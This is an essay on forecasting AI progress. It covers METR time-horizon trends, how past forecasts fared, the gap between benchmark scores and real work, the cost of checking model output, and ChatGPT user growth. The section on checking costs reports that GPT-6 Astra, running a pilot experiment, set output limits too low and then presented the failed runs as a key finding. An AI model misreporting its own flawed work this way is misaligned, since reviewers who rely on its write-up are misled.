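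| Years ahead | Fixed line, slope known | Random walk, 7 years of data | Random walk, 2 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 14 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 17 | 58 |

With seven years of data, a forecast of 100 hours three years ahead therefore means anything from 13 to 750 hours. The table treats K as known, so someone who has to estimate it from a short record needs a wider range.

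Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. They made all 6,391 forecasts the data allowed up to 20 years ahead, basing each on only the five most recent yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with distance much as expected from the formula, but the squared errors were about twice as large as a plain random walk implies. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that persist, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Allowing for that persistence brought the predicted errors into line with the real ones. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long range, although they found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead.

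This is good evidence that technology trends are useful for forecasting, and that past errors can show how much to trust them. But the test benefited somewhat from hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last.

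They found that longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to the 16 yearly changes they tried, which favours METR's long-run doubling time over the recent one. They also found that technologies that improved faster were less predictable, with yearly shocks roughly three-quarters as large as the average yearly improvement. If that ratio held for a horizon that doubles every seven months, K would be 1.3 doublings, nearly twice the value in the table. This extrapolates beyond their data, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, took about ten months to halve in cost.

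### Why one new model could not settle the rate

Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later. A seven-month doubling time predicts

5 · 2^(2.5/7) = 6.4 hours,

and a four-month doubling time predicts

5 · 2^(2.5/4) = 7.7 hours.

METR's estimate was about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of two months. Taken alone, that favours the faster forecast and suggests that even its four-month doubling time was too long. But the 95% confidence interval, as Cotra gave it, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range includes both forecasts, and its lower end is so close to Opus 4.5's horizon that the result barely rules out no progress.

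More time would have helped distinguish the two forecasts more than better measurement would. They differ by only 20% after two and a half months, by a factor of two after nine months, and by a factor of four after nineteen months. METR's recent intervals are so wide that only a fourfold gap would be clear.

The choice of model mattered again. METR published results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and a reader of *tdko's Shortform* noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had a shorter horizon than its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Anyone following only OpenAI's models would have seen the horizon shrink. METR's March correction also lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12.

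### Expectations for 2025

Before 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought progress that year might be very fast because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Greenblatt later said this could have meant a horizon of eight hours by August, which was a plausible scenario but not a central forecast. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. A reader in tdko's thread recalls a more specific prediction for GPT-5 of 15 minutes less than twice o3's horizon, or about 2 hours 50 minutes, which was 0.3 doublings too high.

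*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. Its chart of time horizons included a faster-than-exponential line that reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 25 minutes, about a tenth of that, tdko called it strong evidence against the curve. A co-author of the scenario replied that it was fair to judge them by the chart, but that the line simplified their actual model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict that model's faster-than-exponential path to 2027.

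The line rose faster than actual progress in 2025. According to Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the best 80% horizon passed three hours only in April 2026, so models reached the four hours on the line at least three months late. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was also too high. It put models at 85% in August 2025, when they had reached about 75%. But it had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

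Todd cites an overall pace of 70% to 90% of the scenario's. That is close to what its authors should have expected, because they never offered the scenario as their central forecast. *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for the start of runaway AI progress was already 2028, and several of his co-authors had later dates.

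### Expectations for 2026

Some forecasters became more cautious because of the mistakes of 2025, just before progress sped up. After GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and expected time horizons to double every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's remeasured horizon of 214 minutes, that rate gives a horizon of about 24 hours by 20 November 2026.

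Cotra reached the same figure by a different method. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was five hours, by Opus 4.5. Cotra reasoned that the long-run trend would bring it to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend continued. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40.

Seven weeks later Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February and had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Going from 12 hours to 100 by then takes three doublings at about three and a half months each, so most of the revision came from the higher starting point rather than a change in the expected growth rate.

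Cotra also doubted that anyone would be able to check the forecast. A month-long software project may be little more than a collection of shorter tasks, in which case a model that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage projects of almost any size. The 16-hour limit of METR's task suite was a more immediate obstacle. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* got around it by converting Claude Mythos Preview's rise on Anthropic's capability index into doublings of task length, which gave an estimate of 87 hours. That estimate put the model far above Cotra's January range by April.

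The next measurements came with the new suite in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, the result would be at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March figure. It would also mean that 87 hours was too high for a model from April, unless the new suite is much harder than the old one.

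The table compares both these forecasts and three simple extrapolations with 40 hours. Each extrapolation starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and runs to 20 November 2026 at one of the doubling times METR published in January.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast scenario for 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.8 doublings too fast |
| *AI 2027* chart | 4 hours at 80% success by end of 2025 | 3 hours in April 2026 | at least 3 months too fast |
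| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 24 hours by November 2026 | about 40 hours | 0.7 doublings too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November | 0.7 doublings too slow |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours by end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November | 1.3 doublings too fast so far |
| Doubling every 197 days | 19 hours | about 40 hours | 1.1 doublings too slow |
| Doubling every 131 days | 36 hours | about 40 hours | 0.2 doublings too slow |
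| Doubling every 89 days | 89 hours | about 40 hours | 1.2 doublings too fast |

Forty hours is a rough figure, and it comes from a different set of tasks than the starting point. An error of half a doubling in that figure would change the order of the middle rows, but the evidence from 2026 would still count fairly strongly against the 197-day rate.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has published its forecast changes, which makes its record unusually easy to follow. After *AI 2027*, the group moved its dates later. By the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software, and it should come before AI takes over research as a whole. Three months later, in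 the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his forecast earlier by a similar amount.

In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. By then it had become somewhat less confident in forecasting from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially, and that choice alone can change the date enormously. The group also began to extrapolate company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

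The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which they put five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%. They all now expect AI that outperforms a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, even the forecaster among them with the earliest date saw only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

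A model that gave an outcome less than a 4% chance has failed seriously if that outcome is real. If the overall acceleration were 1.3, the low end of what METR considered plausible, AI's share would be much smaller. METR also said that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues kept using the model but restricted it to the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which give a median of February 2027. This forecast relies on a small share of the simulations from a model that had just done badly, for reasons the group could not establish. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

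### Extrapolation and judgement

In 2025, plain extrapolation was more accurate than the fast scenarios. METR's seven-month line was too slow by about one doubling at worst, while the fast scenarios were off by two or three. The best 2026 forecast in the table is also a plain extrapolation, with a doubling time of 131 days, and Cotra and Greenblatt erred by leaning towards the older, slower trend. But a forecaster in January had three published rates to choose from, with predictions ranging from 19 to 89 hours, and choosing the middle one took judgement. The work on historical technologies would have supported using the trend with the longest record, which turned out to be too slow.

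*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, shows the same tension within one forecast. It put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that Faisal cites for November. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The extrapolation has held up so far. The argument for a slowdown was sensible, and the slowdown may still come in 2027.

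Forecasts based on judgement did worse on other measures. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less. Company leaders somewhat overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

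Todd's explanation for the slow forecasts matches Cotra's reasoning in January. It was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often settled halfway between that rate and the earlier one. Todd had also not realized that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Some events had no trend to extrapolate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

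Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd counts that cautious forecast as correct. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue for 2026 may turn out too high.

These scores represent fewer independent tests than they seem to. Farmer and Lafond had data on 53 technologies with separate histories and still had to run simulations to account for the overlap between forecasts. The AI forecasts above concern one series, and most of their outcomes depend on a handful of models. For example, the high score for Opus 4.6 made every cautious forecast look worse on the same day.

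Forecasts made with different methods can share the same errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares extrapolation over time with Wright's law, which ties a technology's cost to how much of it manufacturers have already produced. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement among the AI Futures Project's methods is likewise weak confirmation, because several of them rely on the same recent acceleration.

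Forecasters also learn from each other and from the same reports, a weakness of expert opinion that Farmer and Lafond warn about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several prominent people who changed their forecasts in the two weeks after METR's findings on Anthropic, and many sceptics who did not. The day after those findings appeared, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If that does not happen by late 2027, a dozen published forecasts may fail together, and counting them as a dozen independent errors would be a mistake.

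## Whether a doubling on benchmarks is a doubling in useful work

Even a perfect forecast of METR's time horizon would apply only to METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have complete instructions and results that a program can mark. Paid work is usually different. A programmer at a company has to remember what colleagues agreed last month, find out what a vague request means, and satisfy people who may disagree about whether the result is good.

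In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin recounts five differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR listed in its first paper. A program scores every task, and no task involves cooperating or competing with anyone. Few tasks require the model to economise on a limited resource, few penalise a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to rate every task that takes a person at least a minute. On the messier half of those tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result.

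The 30% figure is out of date. The best model in that paper had a horizon of about an hour, while the best models of November 2026 have horizons of roughly a working week. The figure is also hard to interpret because messy tasks may take longer, in which case length, rather than messiness, would explain some of the failures.

More recent evidence still shows a gap. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Better prompting or human feedback might make some of these changes acceptable. But if maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, a model without a perfect pass rate would stay below 50% success at every length. It would then have no 50% horizon, even if it produced acceptable code for many tasks.

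Longer tasks are not necessarily worth more, so a model that can handle tasks twice as long may not be able to handle jobs worth twice as much. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

### Judgement and office work

METR's November 2026 update included judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research. Models designed no useful evaluations in these tasks and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review report.

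These results show that models are worse at such work, but not how fast they are improving at it. The evaluation task is an especially poor measure of that rate, because the designs could get much better before METR's staff found any of them useful.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it to be well ahead of Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on the model's results in a speed contest for training a small language model and on information from Anthropic. METR was less certain about AI research as a whole, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate such research.

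In February 2026, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a larger attempt in October, which tested six models on five kinds of work at Epoch, including graphic design and research planning. They graded the models against the standards they apply to employees, where 100% means Epoch could safely hand over the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

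In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

The items that a model still fails may be the hardest, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer produced a simple chart. In the October test, the output for every task would have needed revision or been unacceptable if an employee had submitted it.

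The all-or-nothing standard can also hide progress. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. To succeed half the time, it must meet each one 93% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model could improve for years without finishing much work and then become useful rather suddenly. That had already happened with one task. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed the task from the test and partly automated it. Removing solved tasks keeps the test hard but makes the average score a poor record of progress.

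A model can be useful long before it can do a job alone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a direct measure of useful work, but it comes from a pilot on one task, and running time is unusually easy to measure. The study also compared only the two models, so it doesn't estimate how much either helps compared with working without AI.

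### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs in their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data with METR's chart and concludes that the chart greatly overstates the length of task that AI can do in practice. At 80% success, the horizon that Naam derives from a model's benchmark scores is 33 times the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. A second comparison uses the best model available on 1 September 2026, whose estimated horizon is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

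Naam estimated the benchmark side of both comparisons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into task lengths; METR did not measure it. The 26.7-hour estimate looks too high. The best measured 80% horizon passed three hours in April, so it would have had to double about every six weeks to reach 26.7 hours by September. The fastest rate METR published in January was a doubling every 89 days.

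The 33-fold ratio is more plausible. If Naam used the same OpenAI figure in both comparisons, the ratio implies 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes). A model with a 50% horizon of one working week, as reported for GPT-6 Astra, would have an 80% horizon of seven or eight hours if its success rate fell with task length about as steeply as GPT-5's did. The conversion therefore seems reasonable for that comparison, but the two sides may still differ in whose time they count and which tasks they include.

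METR times people who are new to each task. Witkin cites a small METR comparison in which the engineers who maintained METR's own code worked on it 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. If OpenAI's task lengths are the times its own staff would need, this alone could reduce the 33-fold gap to roughly twofold to sevenfold.

The choice of tasks could matter even more. METR corrects or removes confusing tasks, while requests inside a company may be ambiguous, depend on missing information, or be impossible. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison. The table shows how much impossible tasks could shorten an 80% horizon if a fixed share of tasks fails regardless of length, based on METR's formula and the slope implied by GPT-5's results.

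| Share of tasks that always fail | Overall 80% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 2.4 |
| 15% | 5.6 |
| 18% | 17 |
| 19% | 41 |
| 20% or more | no 80% horizon exists |

If 19% of Google's tasks always failed, that alone would explain the 41-fold gap. Comparing the horizons at 50% success would help test this explanation, because the same 19% would shorten a 50% horizon by less than a factor of two. If the gap at 50% were also around 40-fold, most of it would have to come from something else.

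The gap still matters to users, because an employee whose request fails for lack of a clarifying question still has to do the work. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the model lacked access to a document, the user can supply it, while losing track of long projects can only be fixed by making the model more capable.

### A constant gap or a widening one

Let h be a model's horizon on a benchmark and G the factor by which it exceeds the horizon in real work. The work horizon is then h/G. If G is constant, it leaves the doubling time unchanged, just as a uniform error in the human times would, and progress in real work simply comes later. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, real work would trail the benchmark by 20 months. If G grows exponentially, the work horizon grows more slowly:

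1/T(work) = 1/T(benchmark) − 1/T(gap),

where each T is a doubling time. The table starts with a 12-minute work horizon and assumes that the benchmark horizon doubles every four months.

| Gap doubles every | Work horizon doubles every | Time to reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Never (constant gap) | 4 months | 21 months |
| 24 months | 4.8 months | 26 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 32 months |
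| 6 months | 12 months | 5.3 years |
| 4 months | No growth | Never |

A long-range forecast depends less on the size of today's gap between performance on benchmarks and on real tasks than on whether that gap is growing. In July 2025 METR wrote that it did not know whether the two differed by a constant factor or improved at different rates. Its comparison of fields gave some support to each possibility.

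Models' horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, so they stayed about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the lag, since they caused 75% of the failures on one computer-use benchmark, according to its developers.

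Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. With capability on software tasks doubling every four months, the gap between the two grows about fivefold each year. Driving was the only field for which METR had data from real use instead of a benchmark. But driving is a poor guide to office work, and METR had no data on most of the skills needed in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

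Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark extrapolations did. Four months at one company is a short record, and an 80% horizon can be very unstable. In the example above, a rise from 18% to 19% in the share of tasks that always fail cuts the horizon by more than half. Staff may also assign harder work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate.

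Todd (2026, *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*) argues that people confuse models being worse at some tasks with models improving slowly at them. Todd finds three years of steady improvement on a benchmark that compares models' ratings of philosophical and other conceptual arguments with experts' ratings, and projects that models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. GPT-5.4 completed none of a set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of them in November. Todd grants that models may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, but probably still quickly.

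Most of this evidence still comes from benchmarks, and a rise from zero to 16% has no doubling time. Todd also cites evidence from the use of AI at work. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. The hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin, who had dismissed most AI output as garbage in January, said four months later that agents were doing weeks or months of specialist financial work in hours or days. Spending can reflect hope as well as results, and Griffin is only one customer, but both developments would be unlikely if AI had improved only on test questions.

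Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that benchmark gains can carry over to useful work. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open research question, decades ahead of researchers' median forecast for such problems. Training on problems with known answers evidently helped with problems that nobody had solved. But a computer can check a proof, so this success is much better evidence for other checkable work than for management or research planning.

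On balance, the evidence suggests that the gap between benchmark performance and useful work on a computer is large but fairly steady, with progress in that work coming one to several years after the benchmark gains. It doesn't show that METR's exact doubling time applies to that work. Establishing that would require measuring the same realistic tasks repeatedly over several years, and the closest attempts, such as Epoch's, are less than a year old.

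### Reliability and the cost of checking

The usefulness of a 50% success rate depends on what it costs to find the failures. Suppose a person needs H hours to do a task and k hours to check a model's attempt, and the model succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed task, the expected human time is

k + (1 − p) · H.

If we ignore the cost of running the model, using it saves time only when the checking time k is less than p · H, the probability of success times the time a person would need to do the task. At 50% success, checking must take less than half as long as doing the task by hand. The table gives the expected human time for an eight-hour task.

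| Time to check | 50% success | 80% success | 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 0.7 hours |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 2.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 5.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 6 hours | 10 hours | 7.6 hours | 6.4 hours |

If a model fails half the time on a task that takes a person eight hours, using it saves almost four hours on average when checking its work takes 15 minutes, but wastes two hours when checking takes six hours. When a computer can do the checking, as with a formal proof, even a 1% success rate may be valuable, because a mathematician never has to read the failed attempts. Automatic checking also makes it easy to try again, though this helps less than one might expect because a model fails some tasks on every attempt, as METR found with GPT-5.

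The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer misses one bad result in ten, a model with 50% success leaves errors in 9% of the work the reviewer accepts. At 95% success, the figure is 0.5%. An error rate of 9% might be acceptable in a list of slogan ideas but not in a set of medical doses.

When checking a model's work takes too much effort, people need a model that is nearly always right, and that greatly shortens the tasks they can hand over. If a model's success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's does, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would mean a horizon of about an hour at 95% and eight minutes at 99%. These figures are extrapolated from a formula, not measured. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If so, and horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon would grow from eight minutes to 40 hours in a little under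 three years.

Open-ended work often takes a lot of effort to check because a mistake can look like a result. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the tested models' output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have believed it, and catching the mistake required checking the experiment's setup.

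## How fast chatbot use has grown

People mostly ask chatbots for information and help with writing, not for week-long programming projects, so the number of users won't necessarily grow at the same rate as METR's time horizon.

The most widely quoted figures are OpenAI's counts of weekly active users, the accounts or people that used ChatGPT in a seven-day period. OpenAI publishes them irregularly and in round numbers, often when it has something to promote. Search Engine Land noted that it released one while announcing a $110 billion funding round.

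Fortune (2024) reported that ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users in August 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives the figures from February 2025 to late July 2026, when ChatGPT had just under a billion. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion on 29 September. The latest figure, "over 1.2 billion", comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story from early December.

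The table gives the doubling time between each figure and the one before it.

| Date | Weekly users | Reported by | Added per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 200 million | Fortune | | |
| February 2025 | 400 million | The Next Web | 33 million | 6 months |
| October 2025 | 800 million | The Next Web | 50 million | 8 months |
| February 2026 | 900 million | The Next Web | about 20 million | about 2 years |
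| Late July 2026 | almost 1 billion | The Next Web | about 20 million | almost 3 years |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI | about 100 million | 8 months |
| Early December 2026 | over 1.2 billion | DoNews | unclear | unclear |

The number of ChatGPT users rose by a quarter from October 2025 to late July 2026, a doubling time of roughly 30 months. Growth then returned to its earlier pace for two months. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, said in an interview that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in 30 days and another 100 million in the next 30 (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*).

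Fry's interview appeared in early November, five weeks after OpenAI first cited 1.2 billion, and the December figure was still "over 1.2 billion", so the burst had probably ended by October. If the December number is between 1.2 and 1.3 billion, the doubling time since late July is 11 to 16 months. That is faster than in the spring but much slower than in 2024.

### A constant number instead of a constant percentage

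Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) puts ChatGPT's growth in the first half of 2025 at roughly 50 million new users a month. At a constant 50 million a month, ChatGPT's monthly growth rate would have fallen from 12.5% to less than 7% as it grew from 400 million to 750 million users. The doubling time implied by one month's growth would have lengthened from about 6 months to 11.

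A straight line and an exponential curve can both pass through 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October, so a third figure is needed to compare them. The July figure provides a weak test. Adding 50 million a month gives 650 million in July, while doubling every eight months gives 617 million. Search Engine Journal reports 700 million. The straight line is closer but still too low, because growth was faster before July than between July and October.

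Year-over-year comparisons concealed a slowdown in ChatGPT's growth. In August 2025, CNBC (2025) described growth as accelerating because the number of users had quadrupled in a year, after growing 2.5-fold the year before. Both figures covered twelve months, so they didn't show changes within the year. By October, ChatGPT was adding about 40 million users a month, down from 60 million in the spring.

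### The missed billion

OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that it had missed that goal. In late July, The Information (2026) reported that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion, seven months late. OpenAI later said ChatGPT reached the milestone in August.

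The goal was almost exactly what the exponential trend implied. With a doubling time of eight months, 800 million users in early October would have become a billion in late December. Adding 50 million a month would have reached a billion in February, which was also too early. By February, the recent pace of about 20 million a month pointed to July, which was correct. Extending that pace to late September would have given a total about 150 million too low.

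PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, summarising The Information, gives two reasons for the delay: a user backlash against GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and stronger competition. The backlash fits the timing of the slowdown, but it doesn't explain well why growth was still slow the following spring. Competition fits the longer period better. Bloomberg Law also mentions that OpenAI struggled to keep subscribers.

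Saturation in rich countries probably contributed. By mid-2025, 30% of internet users in high-income countries already used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI data that Epoch AI cites. In three polls of American adults between June and November 2025, the share who said they used AI tools at least once a week rose from 36.5% to 37.0% and then to 38.9%. Over roughly the same months, ChatGPT's worldwide user count rose by more than 100 million, so most of the new users must have been outside the United States.

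### Adoption curves and the ceiling

The logistic curve is the simplest description of how growth slows in a limited market. The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, adds a second route to adoption:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N).

N is the number of people who have adopted the product, and M, the ceiling, is the number who ever will. The second bracket is the number who will adopt but haven't yet, and the first is the chance that any one of them adopts in the next month. Part of that chance, p, does not depend on other users and covers people who respond to advertising or news. The rest comes from imitation and grows from zero to q as the product spreads. When p = 0, the model becomes the logistic curve.

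Suppose the ceiling is 2 billion people, p is 1% a month and q is 10% a month.

| Users so far | Chance that a non-user joins | Non-users left | New users per month | Monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2,000 million | 20 million | |
| 200 million | 2% | 1,800 million | 36 million | 18% |
| 400 million | 3% | 1,600 million | 48 million | 12% |
| 800 million | 5% | 1,200 million | 60 million | 7.5% |
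| 1,200 million | 7% | 800 million | 56 million | 4.7% |
| 1,600 million | 9% | 400 million | 36 million | 2.3% |

Between 600 million and 1.2 billion users, the monthly gain stays between 56 and 61 million, because imitation strengthens about as fast as the supply of non-users shrinks. We would therefore expect a run of months with constant gains near the middle of an S-curve. Such a run could also be an accident of timing, and it doesn't directly indicate where the ceiling is.

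ChatGPT's early user figures do little to determine the ceiling of a logistic curve fitted to them. Such a curve has three unknowns, so exactly one passes through any three suitable points. The curve through 200 million users in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 700 million in July 2025 has a ceiling of about 8.2 billion, roughly everyone alive. Replacing the July figure with October's 800 million lowers the ceiling to 1.5 billion. An October figure of 850 million would have given a ceiling of 2.0 billion, and 750 million would have given 1.2 billion, which ChatGPT has already reached. OpenAI's rounding alone could account for a good part of that range.

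Search Engine Journal applies a well-known scheme in which the first 16% of a market are innovators and early adopters, the next 34% are the early majority, and growth takes off at around 20%. Applying the scheme requires knowing the size of the market. If the market is 1.5 billion people, ChatGPT had reached 47% of it in July 2025, and its fastest growth would be nearly over. If the market is 8.2 billion, ChatGPT had reached 9%, and all of its fastest growth would be still to come.

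The next table extends three curves that pass through the figures for February and October 2025. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1.5 billion.

| Date | Reported | Doubling every 8 months | 50 million a month | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 900 million | 1,130 million | 1,000 million | 1,000 million |
| July 2026 | almost 1,000 million | 1,740 million | 1,250 million | 1,210 million |
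| September 2026 | 1,200 million | 2,070 million | 1,350 million | 1,270 million |

The exponential curve was badly wrong within a year. The logistic curve came within 6% of the September figure, but it was about 20% too high in July and predicted neither the lull nor the burst of growth that followed. One good match after two poor ones is weak evidence for a ceiling of 1.5 billion.

Another, more basic problem is that percentage growth in the Bass model can only fall when p, q and M are fixed, whereas ChatGPT's has risen at least twice. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, from The News in Data, reports that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, within a year of its launch. That number took about nine months to double and only six to double again, and growth picked up again in August 2026. The model was designed for first purchases of durable goods,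 but OpenAI keeps changing ChatGPT and its price, and users can leave.

Growth that started at different times in different countries could also produce such a pattern, because the worldwide total is a sum of many S-curves. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that weekly users have grown fastest since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that rank lower on the United Nations' Human Development Index. These are relative rates, which are easiest to achieve from a small base, but India is no longer a small market. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT's daily users there grew sevenfold in about a year, and by December 2025 it had more than twice as many users in India as in the United States.

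### What a user count includes

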